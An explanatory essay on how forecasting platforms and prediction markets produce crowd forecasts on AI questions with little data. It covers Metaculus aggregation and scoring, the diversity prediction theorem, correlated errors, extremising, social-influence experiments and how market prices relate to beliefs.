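# Crowd forecasts on AI questions with little data, and when they are informative

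## What a forecasting platform asks for and what it publishes

A forecasting platform is a website that collects many people's estimates of how likely future events are and combines them into one published number. On a *forecasting poll*, participants state probabilities directly and earn scores for accuracy once the outcome is clear. On a *prediction market*, they trade contracts that pay out if the event happens, and readers take the price as a probability. The best-known forecasting poll for questions about artificial intelligence is Metaculus, which physicist Anthony Aguirre and astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded in 2015. One of its most quoted questions is when artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at human level, will arrive.

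Metaculus claims that forecasting is most valuable for problems with many variables, or where a lack of data makes explicit models hard to use. Many AI questions fit that description. But scarce data also leaves forecasters with little to reason from, and some questions may never get an answer that their forecasts could be scored against. Whether the crowd's forecast is informative in such cases depends partly on how the platform produces it, which is easiest to see by following a single question.

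### From a wording to a set of forecasts

On 15 March 2023, a day after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, Metaculus opened the question *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023). It drew 1,229 forecasters, who could revise their forecasts while the question was open. Metaculus had set the closing date at 14 May 2026, but the question ended when OpenAI announced the model on 7 August 2025.

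The *resolution criteria*, the written conditions that settle how a question turned out, determine what counts as an announcement. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, and its administrators follow that text rather than the background notes printed with it. A question's title can mislead. The criteria for *Will OpenAI release a new GPT-5 model before March 31, 2026?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, admitted any new model with "GPT-5" in its official name, including specialised variants, and excluded only minor updates to existing models. The market resolved Yes, and a reader who saw only the title could easily have taken the result for news of a major advance.

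Metaculus ran two more questions on the same event. *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024) was about the model's release rather than its announcement, and *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) was a yes-or-no question. Both date questions resolved to 7 August, but they would have had different answers if OpenAI had announced the model in August and released it in December.

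On a yes/no question, each participant gives one probability. On a numeric question, such as what the best score on a given test will be in December, each gives a distribution, a curve that spreads 100% of their belief over the possible values. Date questions work the same way, with days along the axis. Forecasters drag one slider to put the peak on the most likely date and others to change the shape of the curve. They can combine up to five curves with different weights, which helps if a model seems likely to be released either this summer or not for two years. If the range has an open end, they can put some of the probability beyond it.

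The last community distribution for the GPT-5 announcement put 25% on dates before 30 July 2025, 50% before 14 August, 75% before 12 September, and 2.4% after 15 May 2026. The headline forecast was the median, 14 August, which missed by a week. This small error is less impressive than it looks because the crowd made the forecast only days before the announcement, after more than two years of revisions. Anyone who quotes a crowd's forecast should also say when it was made.

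*Resolution* is the official decision, made after the event, on how a question turned out. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve a question, though for a few very important questions the platform names a person or panel in advance to decide. Administrators resolve a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened. They did this with a question about Russian troops entering Kyiv in 2022, because no clear evidence showed whether the required 100 soldiers had entered the city. They annul a question when the facts are clear but the wording is not. Metaculus gives the example of a question about when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition", a word that researchers define in different ways. Forecasts on ambiguous and annulled questions earn no score, so a platform's track record covers only questions that had clear answers.

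Manifold leaves more to the person who writes the question. In *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?*, the creator promised to resolve the market to their own subjective probability if no proper test came out in time, so traders were betting partly on one person's opinion.

### How Metaculus combines the forecasts

The number Metaculus publishes, the *community prediction*, is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The calculation keeps each person's latest forecast, orders these from the oldest (*n* = 1) to the newest (*n* = *N*), and gives the *n*th a weight

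$$w(n) \propto e^{\sqrt{n}}$$

On a yes/no question, the community prediction is the weighted median of the individual probabilities. On a date question, the same weights combine the individual curves into one community curve, and its median is the headline date. A few extreme entries hardly move a median, and the weights keep it from lagging far behind the news. Roughly √*N* people have to update their forecasts to shift the number substantially.

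Recent forecasts get much more weight than older ones. With 100 standing forecasts, the newest 12 carry about half of the total weight, and with 1,229, the newest 47 or so do. So even when many people have made forecasts, the published number may reflect far fewer current opinions. Some questions also have few forecasters. In October 2025, the published date for *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?*, a question by the user exmateriae (2025), was based on forecasts from 16 people.

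Metaculus also withdraws a forecast by default after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or confirms it. For a question that runs three years, that is about four months. Withdrawals can change the published figure even if nobody changes their mind. In an example from Metaculus, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, it drops to 50%. The default calculation of the community prediction excludes forecasts by bots.

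When a question opens, Metaculus temporarily hides the community prediction from everyone so that the first few forecasts do not anchor later ones. Many tournament questions hide it for longer, because the crowd does better than most of its members and a participant could score decently just by copying it. The prediction normally becomes visible at the question's "spot scoring time", which was one day after opening for the GPT-5 date question and about two weeks for the yes/no version. So anyone who joined the date question after its first day could probably see the crowd's answer before giving their own.

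Until November 2024 Metaculus also maintained a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction. It weighted people by their past performance and then *extremised* the result (moved it further from 50%), which Metaculus justified as a correction for systematic human biases. It was only slightly more accurate than the community prediction. On questions that resolved in 2021, its average error was 0.107, against 0.108 for the community prediction, on the Brier scale described next. The old values remain on the site.

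### Scores

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting poll, calculates a Brier score for each day a participant has an active forecast, then averages the daily scores to get the participant's score for the question, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

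Squaring the gap has a useful consequence. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*. The score he or she should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on the report, and the term before it is zero only when *p* = *q*, so an honest report gets the best expected score. A formula with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a sensible-looking rule that lacks it, in which the score is the probability a person gave to the right answer. Under that rule, someone who knows that a fair die shows a six one time in six gets a higher score on average by claiming 5% than by reporting the true probability.

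For numeric and date questions the Brier score extends to the *continuous ranked probability score*:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\big)^2\,dx$$

Here *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the outcome falls at or before *x*, *y* is the actual outcome, and the bracketed term is 1 from *y* onwards and 0 before it. In effect, the formula treats a date question as a series of yes/no questions (whether the event happens by 1 August, by 2 August, and so on) and adds up their Brier scores. Suppose the event happens on 1 August, and a forecaster gave that day and 11 August a probability of 50% each. The forecast is off by 0.5 for ten days, so the score is 10 × 0.5² = 2.5 days. A forecaster who was certain of 11 August would score 10 days.

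Metaculus instead uses a log score, which is the natural log of the probability a participant gave to what happened or, on date questions, of the height of their curve at the actual date. For yes/no questions, its Baseline score rescales this to 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), so a 50% forecast scores 0 and near-certainty in the right answer scores almost 100. An 80% forecast gains 68 points if right and loses 132 if wrong. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly at extreme probabilities. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Metaculus prefers logs because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences. It also has a Peer score, which measures how far a person's log score beat those of the other participants on the same question.

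Both scores average over the whole scheduled life of a question, and any time left after an early resolution counts as zero. This rule stops people from gaming questions that can resolve Yes early but No only at the end. It also means that a forecast, good or bad, barely affects anyone's record when an AI question resolves long before its closing date. The user qumeric (2022) set *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI)?* to close at the end of 2079. Metaculus resolved it to 3 February 2025, almost ten months before the date the community had forecast, so about 96% of the scheduled lifetime counted as zero. The same rule helps to explain why the crowd earned a Baseline score of only 7.0 on the GPT-5 announcement, since about a quarter of that question's scheduled life remained when it resolved.

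Contests can use simpler rules. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) ranks entrants for a $10,000 prize pool by their forecasts as of 17 January, and later updates do not count towards the prizes.

### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A score on a single question shows little, since a well-judged 80% forecast will score badly one time in five. It takes many questions to check *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% will happen.

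A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still give no help in telling which events to expect. If 50 of 100 yes/no questions resolve Yes, a forecaster who answers 50% every time has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.25. A second forecaster answers 90% on half of the questions, of which 45 resolve Yes, and 10% on the other half, of which 5 do. The second forecaster is just as well calibrated but gets a better Brier score of 0.09, because those forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

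*Metaculus predictions are much better than low information*, a post on a discussion forum, used a mechanical rule to forecast the platform's yes/no questions, estimating each probability from how earlier questions in the same category had resolved. On AI questions the rule scored 0.248, barely better than answering 50% to every question. Knowing how often AI questions resolve Yes therefore helps little in predicting any one of them.

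Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, describe the Metaculus record on yes/no questions as strong, but report that about half of the observed frequencies fell inside a 90% interval around the line of perfect calibration. A perfectly calibrated crowd should have about nine in ten inside, so their result is better evidence of rough calibration than of close calibration.

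### Other platforms

Forecasters on Metaculus stake no money. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses this difference from the real-money markets Kalshi and Polymarket. Metaculus forecasters are motivated by rankings, medals, some cash prizes and, Metaculus says, the wish to be right. The other main sources of quoted AI forecasts differ in who takes part and what participants stand to lose.

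| Source | Who takes part | What they stake | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open | Anyone with an account | No money; accuracy scores | A crowd forecast |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Anyone with an account, plus selected forecasters | No money; accuracy scores | A crowd forecast, with analysis for policymakers |
| Manifold | Anyone with an account | Play money | A market "chance" |
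| Kalshi | Customers of a US-regulated exchange | Dollars | Contract prices |
| Polymarket | Traders with a funded account | Cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar | Contract prices |
| Invited expert panels | People whom the organiser selects | Usually nothing; some panels pay a fee | Medians and ranges, often with reasons |

### Three reasons for calling an AI question unknowable

People who dismiss crowd forecasts about AI often say that the questions are unknowable. They can mean quite different things by it.

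*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction and checking, proposes that governments rethink their plans if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research. A forecasting platform could write criteria for that and might well resolve the question within a few years. But no earlier field of research has built a product that went on to do most of the field's work, so forecasters lack a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases whose outcomes would give them a starting estimate. A question with neither a reference class nor a helpful measured trend is a *thin-data question*.

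Or they may mean that nobody will be able to score the forecasts, because the outcome will come too late or never. One such *unscorable question* is whether AI will have caused human extinction by 2100. It can't resolve to No before 2100, and if the answer were Yes, nobody would be alive to score the forecasts.

The remaining complaint is that people use "AGI" loosely. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. "AGI" can refer to either, so a crowd without a fixed definition averages answers to different questions. Careful criteria can fix this, but they make the question narrower than the one most readers have in mind.

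A question can have one of these faults without the others. Forecasters on the GPT-5 announcement had only a few earlier OpenAI releases to reason from, but the event was easy to recognise and came within two and a half years, so they received scores.

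## Why combining many estimates works, and when it cannot

More than a thousand people forecast the GPT-5 announcement, and most readers would trust their combined estimate over that of one forecaster picked at random. Simple algebra shows why this is reasonable, and also how a combined estimate can be badly wrong no matter how many people contribute.

### The error of a crowd

Suppose *n* people guess a quantity whose true value is *θ*. Write *xᵢ* for person *i*'s guess and *x̄* for the mean of all the guesses. Each person's error then splits into the distance from the guess to the crowd's mean and the distance from that mean to the truth:

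$$x_i - \theta = (x_i - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x} - \theta)$$

Now square both sides and average over everyone. Squaring produces a cross term, 2(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*x̄* − *θ*), but this averages to zero because the guesses above the mean and those below it balance exactly. Rearranging the rest gives

$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\theta)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

The squared error of the crowd's mean guess equals the average squared error of the individual guesses minus the variance of those guesses. This is the diversity prediction theorem.

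If the true value is 40 and three people guess 10, 20 and 60, their squared errors are 900, 400 and 400, which average 567. The variance of the guesses around their mean of 30 is 467. The difference is 100, which is the squared error of the mean. Each person missed by at least 20, but the mean missed by only 10 because one guess was too high and the other two were too low, so their errors partly cancelled.

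Guesses of 10, 15 and 20 are all below the true value of 40, so their errors don't cancel. The crowd's mean of 15 misses by 25, which gives a squared error of 625. That is only slightly better than the average individual squared error of 642, because the variance of the guesses is only 17. The person who guessed 20 was closer than the crowd.

A variance is never negative, so the mean's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of the individual estimates. This is true of any group, even one whose members are biased or copy each other. It also applies to yes/no questions, because the Brier score is a squared error. If three people give 50%, 70% and 90% to an event that happens, their Brier scores average 0.117, while their mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The guarantee covers only the mean, but Metaculus publishes a median. If the true value is 40 and the guesses are 0,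 0 and 40, the median has a squared error of 1,600, while the individual squared errors average 1,067.

Disagreement helps a crowd when the people who add it are about as accurate as everyone else, but it can hurt when they are much less accurate. If a fourth person who guesses 190 joins the group of 10, 20 and 60, the variance rises from 467 to 5,150. The average individual squared error rises even more, so the crowd's squared error goes from 100 to 900.

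Before a question resolves, the variance is the only one of the formula's three quantities that anyone can calculate, because the crowd's error and the average individual error both depend on the true answer. A small variance is easy to mistake for accuracy. Someone who saw the guesses 10, 15 and 20 without knowing the true answer would probably think the guessers were well informed.

### Random errors and shared errors

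Averaging removes the errors that differ from person to person and keeps the ones that people share. To see how much this matters, let σ² be the variance of one person's error and *ρ* the correlation between the errors of any two people. The variance of the mean adds up *n* individual variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to *ρ*σ², and divides by *n*²:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

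As *n* grows, the second term in the bracket shrinks towards zero, while *ρ* does not change. A crowd of *n* people is therefore as good as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent people, which is never more than 1/*ρ*.

| Forecasters | Worth at *ρ* = 0 | Worth at *ρ* = 0.1 | Worth at *ρ* = 0.3 | Worth at *ρ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

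When forecasters' errors correlate at 0.3, the average of a thousand forecasts is about as accurate as the average of 3.3 independent ones. If individual forecasts of a date have a standard error of ten years, averaging a thousand independent forecasts would reduce it to about four months. With a correlation of 0.3, a thousand forecasts would reduce it only to five and a half years, and ten would reduce it to about six. The average of ten forecasts whose errors correlate at 0.1 is more accurate than the average of a thousand whose errors correlate at 0.3, so a platform with a thousand such forecasters would gain more from finding people who think differently than from finding more people.

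The formula so far assumes that errors average out to zero over many questions. If people also share a bias *b* on every question, the crowd's expected squared error is *b*² plus the variance above. Increasing *n* does not reduce *b*², so even an infinitely large group would not get the answer exactly right. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) treats a shared bias as the normal case, because people have cognitive biases in common.

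For example, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich for six facts about Swiss geography, migration and crime (*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, 2011). The median first guess was too low on all six. It was 300 kilometres for the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, which is 734 kilometres, and 4,000 for the number of assaults registered in 2006, which was 9,272.

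The means of the same guesses were all 59% to 1,356% too high, because a few students were wrong by orders of magnitude. The mean was closer to the truth than the individual first guesses in only 21.3% of cases. This is consistent with the guarantee above, which compares the mean's squared error with the *average* squared error of the guesses. A few enormous errors raise that average so much that the mean's error can be below it and still be larger than most individual errors. When Lorenz and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the guesses instead, the combined estimate was closer to the truth than the individual first guesses in 77.1% of cases.

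A bias that repeats can at least be corrected. Anyone who had seen how the first five medians in Zurich missed would have adjusted the sixth upwards, but would have struggled to say by how much, since the misses ranged from 0.7% to 61%. To make such a correction, a platform needs several similar questions that have already resolved.

### When everyone has read the same few facts

When a question has little data, most forecasters have read the same things. Suppose a platform asks whether a new kind of AI system will reach the public within a year of its first demonstration. Forecasters can find two comparable cases, and in both the system did so.

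A standard Bayesian way to handle this is to treat the underlying success rate as unknown and to describe one's starting opinion, or *prior*, by two numbers, *α* and *β*. These work like imaginary successes and failures that the forecaster has already seen. After *s* successes in *m* real cases, the probability of success in the next case is

$$\frac{\alpha + s}{\alpha + \beta + m}$$

One forecaster has no strong opinion and starts with *α* = 1 and *β* = 1, a probability of 50%. The two cases raise her probability to 3/4, or 75%. Another thinks that new technology usually arrives late and starts with *α* = 1 and *β* = 9, a probability of 10%. The same two cases raise his to 3/12, or 25%. The evidence moved her by 25 percentage points and him by 15, but they end up 50 points apart because they started with different priors. Both did the arithmetic correctly, and two cases can't show which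 prior is better.

If a question instead had 200 past cases, of which 140 were successes, the same two people would say 69.8% and 67.1%. With that much data the choice of prior hardly matters, so a crowd of such forecasters would agree because of the evidence.

Suppose a thousand people answer the question with only two cases. If 501 of them think like the first forecaster and 499 like the second, the median is 75%. If two people switch sides, it is 25%. Real crowds have a wider variety of priors, so their medians move more smoothly, but they still depend on the mix of priors. The published number reflects two facts that everyone already had and the typical prior of the people who happened to take part. Recruiting another thousand people from the same population would measure that prior more precisely but add almost no information about the AI system.

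The combined estimate still has some use here. By the error identity, the mean forecast does at least as well as the forecasters on average, so it is a safer choice than one forecaster picked at random. Averaging also reduces the influence of unusual priors that only a few forecasters hold. Some participants may also have evidence that the public lacks. If one works on the system, another knows the regulator and a third follows the supply of chips, the combined estimate can reflect more information than any one of them has.

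### Extremising

When people hold separate pieces of evidence, a plain average of their estimates underweights that evidence. The usual remedy is to extremise the average, pushing it further towards 0 or 1, as the retired Metaculus Prediction did. Whether this helps depends on how much of the evidence people share.

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) works this out for forecasts of whether a borrower will default on a loan. Two experts start with *α* = 1 and *β* = 1, as the first forecaster did above, and each examines two past loans. All the loans ended in default, so both experts report 75%. If they examined four different loans, someone who knew about all four would put the probability at 5/6, or 83%. If they had one loan in common, there are only three defaults to count, and the probability is 4/5, or 80%. If they examined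 the same two loans, it is 75%.

The average falls short in the first case because each expert's 75% already includes some weight on the starting point of 50%, which a combined forecast should include only once. The gap widens with more experts. If ten experts each saw a different pair of defaults, they would all report 75%, but the right conclusion from their twenty defaults would be 95%. They would give the same reports if they had all studied the same two defaults, and then 75% would be the right conclusion.

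When experts share information, it can even be right to move their average closer to 50%. Suppose one expert reports 75% and the other 50%, with one loan in common. The first must have seen two defaults, so the shared loan defaulted and the second expert's other loan was repaid. Two defaults in three loans give 60%, which is less extreme than the average of 62.5%. Lichtendahl and colleagues call this *anti-extremising*.

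One common formula replaces an average *p* with

$$\frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

where *a* is greater than 1. With *a* = 2.5, an average of 70% becomes 89%. If everyone had the same evidence and 70% was correct, the expected Brier score goes from 0.21 to 0.247, which is almost as bad as answering 50%. The loss is just as large in the other direction, if the evidence was separate, 89% was correct, and the platform published 70%.

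Extremising also requires a starting point to push the combined forecast away from. In an example from Lichtendahl and colleagues, it rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10% of days. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow has seen signs of rain, so separate evidence from several such forecasters should push the combined forecast up, away from 10%. Many methods assume a starting point of 50% and would push it down. On a question with little data, people disagree about the starting point, so it may be unclear which way to extremise.

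Research on real forecasts fits this account. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) notes that extremising generally improves averages, but that teams of superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, often need little or none. They know a great deal and work together, so each member's forecast already contains much of what the others know. Shared information may also explain why the Metaculus Prediction gained so little over the community prediction, since people on Metaculus can read each other's comments and see the crowd's forecast. But the Metaculus Prediction also weighted people by past performance, so we can't isolate the effect of extremising from its record.

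In principle, an aggregator can learn from past results how much to adjust a combined forecast. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their method on statistical models' forecasts for 1,056,724 home loans and 72,983 used cars. Nobody has a record of that size for AI questions with little data.

### What happens when people see each other's estimates

Showing participants the crowd's forecast might spread good information, but it might also lead to herding, in which people follow each other and their errors become more alike. Two well-known experiments seem to give conflicting evidence about which effect is stronger.

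In the first of them, the Zurich study, Lorenz and colleagues ran twelve sessions, each with twelve students in separate cubicles. The students answered each of six questions five times in a row. Every answer within 40% of the truth earned money, and answers within 10% earned the most. Between rounds, the students saw no one else's answers on two of the questions, the average of the group's previous answers on another two, and all twelve answers from every earlier round on the other two. The questions rotated through these conditions from session to session.

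Seeing other people's answers greatly narrowed the spread of guesses but did not significantly reduce the crowd's error. It also left the true value closer to the edge of the range. To measure this, the researchers sorted the guesses and counted how many they had to remove from each end before the rest no longer enclosed the true value. Social information lowered this count by about one, out of a possible six. Students who saw others' answers also became more confident than those who saw none.

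In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) ran a larger online experiment with 1,360 people. Participants looked at pictures and estimated, for example, how many calories a meal contained or what percentage of a crowd wore hats. Each person answered three times, and more accurate answers earned more money, up to $2.50. Each of the thirteen trials had two networks of 40 people. In the *decentralised* network, everyone saw the average answer of four others. In the *centralised* network, one person was connected to all the rest, who saw only that person's answers. The other 320 people, in eight control groups, revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

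Becker reports that in the decentralised networks, the spread of guesses fell by 43% between the first and third answers, much as the Zurich results would suggest. But here the crowd also became more accurate. The average individual error fell by 23%, the error of the group's median by 12% and that of its mean by 10%. In the control groups, individual error fell by 3% and the group's estimates did not change significantly, so revising answers alone can't explain the gain.

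The groups improved because people with larger initial errors made larger revisions, with a correlation of 0.41. Some of this correlation was inevitable, because people who are far from the truth also tend to be far from their neighbours. Adjusting for that distance reduced the correlation to 0.25. Accurate people held on to their answers and so drew the others towards them. Groups in which this pattern was stronger also improved more.

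If the three people who guessed 10, 20 and 60 all move halfway towards their mean of 30, their guesses become 20, 25 and 45. The mean is still 30, so the crowd's squared error is still 100, but the average individual squared error drops from 567 to 217. If instead only the least accurate person moves, from 10 to 30, the mean rises to 36.7 and the crowd's squared error drops to 11.

The first of these two cases is roughly what happened in Zurich. By the error identity, if the variance falls and the crowd's error stays the same, the average individual error must fall. Becker cites a later re-analysis of the Zurich data that confirmed this. The students learned from each other, even though the crowd's estimate improved little.

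The two experiments had similar results for the spread and for individual accuracy, and differ only on whether the crowd's estimate improved. Unequal influence can't easily explain the difference, since everyone in Zurich received the same information about the group. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of the size he and his co-authors later found. That is plausible, because Lorenz and colleagues observed a slight fall in the crowd's error, especially when students saw the average. They attributed this to a quirk of their questions. The averages students saw were far too high and most guesses were too low, so moving towards the average happened to bring many people closer to the truth.

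In the centralised networks, the spread of answers fell by 42%, but the crowd did not reliably become more accurate. It improved when the central person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth and got worse when that answer pulled the group away from it.

How evenly influence should be spread across a group depends on the distribution of its first guesses. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) re-analysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Concentrated influence led to smaller errors than evenly spread influence when most guesses were low and a few were enormous, but to larger errors when the guesses were closer to a bell curve. A few wild guesses can badly distort a simple mean, and a person placed at the centre at random is unlikely to have made one of them.

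It is less certain how far these findings apply to forecasting. In a second experiment, on financial forecasts, Becker found that individuals again became more accurate after seeing other people's estimates, but the group's mean did not appreciably improve. He notes that noise in financial outcomes may have hidden a small effect. Diversity also matters for groups of language models. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) found that sharing forecasts slightly helped groups of different models but did not help groups of copies of one model.

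On Metaculus, everyone sees the same aggregate, as in one of the Zurich conditions. Hiding it at first doesn't stop forecasters from all reading the same prominent report about AI, which may then influence the crowd much as a person at the centre of a network would. Exchanging estimates improved the crowd's estimate when some people had better evidence than others and trusted it enough to resist changing their answers. On a question with little data, there may be no one with better evidence, and a forecaster who resists changing an answer may just have a stronger prior. This kind of exchange also can't correct a crowd whose members all err in the same direction. If the guesses are 10, 15 and 20 and the true value is 40, no weighted average of the guesses will reach it.

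## Prediction markets and forecasting polls compared

A prediction market also shows people what others think, because each trade can move a price that everyone sees, but participants have to risk money or play money to move it. A trader who thinks a contract is too cheap buys it, which pushes the price up, and traders who are often right end up with more to bet. Supporters of markets argue that this makes a price more accurate than an average of opinions. For AI questions, whether it does depends largely on how many people trade, how much they disagree and how long they have to wait for their money.

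### How a price forms

A typical "yes" contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The matching "no" contract pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. Someone who holds one of each is certain to receive $1, so when "yes" costs $0.40, "no" should cost about $0.60. Buying "no" is the same bet as selling "yes".

Many markets use an *order book*, a public list of the prices at which people offer to buy and sell. Suppose the best offer to buy "yes" is $0.40 and the best offer to sell is $0.46. Someone who buys immediately pays $0.46, and that becomes the latest price. If the next person sells immediately, the latest price drops to $0.40, even though nobody has changed their mind about the event. The six-cent gap between the two offers is the *bid-ask spread*, which tends to be wide when few people trade. The latest price can also be out of date, because it changes only when people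 trade at a new price.

The alternative is an *automated market maker*, a program that always quotes a price and trades with anyone. A common design, the logarithmic market scoring rule, comes from the economist Robin Hanson. It sets the price of "yes" at

$$p_{\text{yes}} = \frac{e^{q_{\text{yes}}/b}}{e^{q_{\text{yes}}/b} + e^{q_{\text{no}}/b}}$$

where *q* counts the contracts of each kind that traders have bought, and *b* controls how far a purchase moves the price. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, give an example with *b* = 250. In a new market, both contracts cost $0.50. If someone buys 100 "yes" contracts, the price rises to 1.49/2.49, or about $0.60. It climbs with every contract, so the buyer pays about $0.55 on average. She gains $45 if the event happens and loses $55 if it doesn't.

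Her gain of $45 is 250 × (ln 0.599 − ln 0.5), which is *b* times her improvement to the market's log score. If the event doesn't happen, the same formula applied to the price of "no" gives her loss. So this kind of market is close to a forecasting poll that pays each person for improving on the previous forecast and charges them for making it worse. The operator covers the cost, which can't exceed *b* ln 2, or about $173 in this example.

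A prediction market with a market maker always has a price, even if nobody who knows about the question has traded. A new market shows 50% before anyone has traded.

Atanasov and colleagues compared the two designs with data from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. In the tournament's third season, the project randomly assigned 664 people to an order-book market and 679 to one with a market maker, both using play money. Over 147 questions, the order book had an average Brier score of 0.123 and the market maker 0.106, which is 14% lower. The project's researchers count the squared error on both "yes" and "no", so their Brier scores are twice those on the usual scale. The order book did worst soon after a question opened and on questions with fewer than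 100 traders, though the correlation with the number of traders was only 0.17.

### Who influences the number

A poll counts everyone who gives a forecast, including people who would never bet on it. A market gives influence only to people who trade, and more to those who trade more. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) reports that in one Good Judgment Project market with 535 participants, the ten most active accounted for 44% of the volume of shares ordered. This is an advantage if those ten know the most. As contracts pay out, money moves from poor forecasters to good ones, so the better forecasters gain influence. But a contract about AI in ten years' time won't pay out for ten years. Until then, the price depends on money that traders made elsewhere, and someone who is rich and has a strong opinion about AI can move it without ever having been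 right about AI.

Polls can instead weight people by their track record. In the project's last season, the formula for its ordinary team polls gave the most accurate forecaster about 16 times as much weight as the median one. This formula also needs resolved questions. Questions about AI in ten years' time haven't resolved yet, so the track records will have to come from other questions.

A poll also collects more precise information. A participant who types 60% states a belief, but a trader who buys at $0.40 shows only that she thinks the contract is worth more than that. Someone who puts the event at 41% and someone who puts it at 95% can both place that order. We can learn a little more from the size of the order, but it also depends on the trader's budget and appetite for risk.

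A poll's operator can keep all the individual forecasts and combine them again later with a different formula. This doesn't work for a market, because every trader was reacting to the price at the time. Atanasov and colleagues could calculate how their polls would have done with fewer teams, but not how their market would have done with fewer traders. They could only adjust the market's prices afterwards. However, anyone who tries enough formulas on old questions will find one that looks impressive, so the project set its formulas for each season using data from earlier seasons.

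### What a price measures

A price of $0.30 does not necessarily mean that traders, on average, give the event a 30% chance, although many people read it that way. The economist Charles Manski (2005) showed this in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, using a model in which traders have equal budgets, or at least budgets unrelated to their beliefs, and care only about their expected winnings. Each trader therefore spends their whole budget on "yes" if their probability is above the price, and on "no" if it is below.

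At a price *π*, a dollar buys 1/*π* "yes" contracts or 1/(1 − *π*) "no" contracts. Every "yes" needs a matching "no", so the market balances when

$$\frac{P(q > \pi)}{\pi} = \frac{P(q < \pi)}{1-\pi}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad P(q > \pi) = \pi$$

where *q* is a trader's belief. The price settles where the share of traders who think it is too low equals the price itself.

Suppose 100 traders have $1 each, and 70 of them put the chance that some AI system will arrive at 20% while the other 30 put it at 90%. The price will be $0.30, because at that price the optimists spend $30 on 100 "yes" contracts and the sceptics spend $70 on 100 "no" contracts. But the average belief is 41%, and the median, which a platform like Metaculus would publish if it weighted everyone equally, is 20%. If each optimist had $3 instead of $1, the price would be $0.56, even though no one's opinion had changed.

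Manski also showed that at a price *π*, the average belief must lie between *π*² and 2*π* − *π*². The average is lowest when everyone who buys "yes" thinks the probability is barely above the price and everyone else thinks the event is impossible. A price of $0.50 is consistent with any average from 25% to 75%. At $0.05, the range is only 0.25% to 9.75%. Manski would call a range that narrow informative, but its top is 39 times its bottom, and for a possible catastrophe that ratio may matter more than the width.

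Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, reply that real traders rarely bet everything they have. They start with a standard model of caution, in which people maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. A trader with wealth *y* then buys

$$x = y\,\frac{q-\pi}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

contracts. With $100, a belief of 60% and a price of $0.50, that is 40 contracts for $20. Manski's trader would buy 200. Because cautious traders buy or sell in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price, purchases and sales cancel exactly when the price equals the average belief. In the example with 70 sceptics and 30 optimists, it would be $0.41. If the people who hold one opinion are richer, the price equals the average weighted by wealth.

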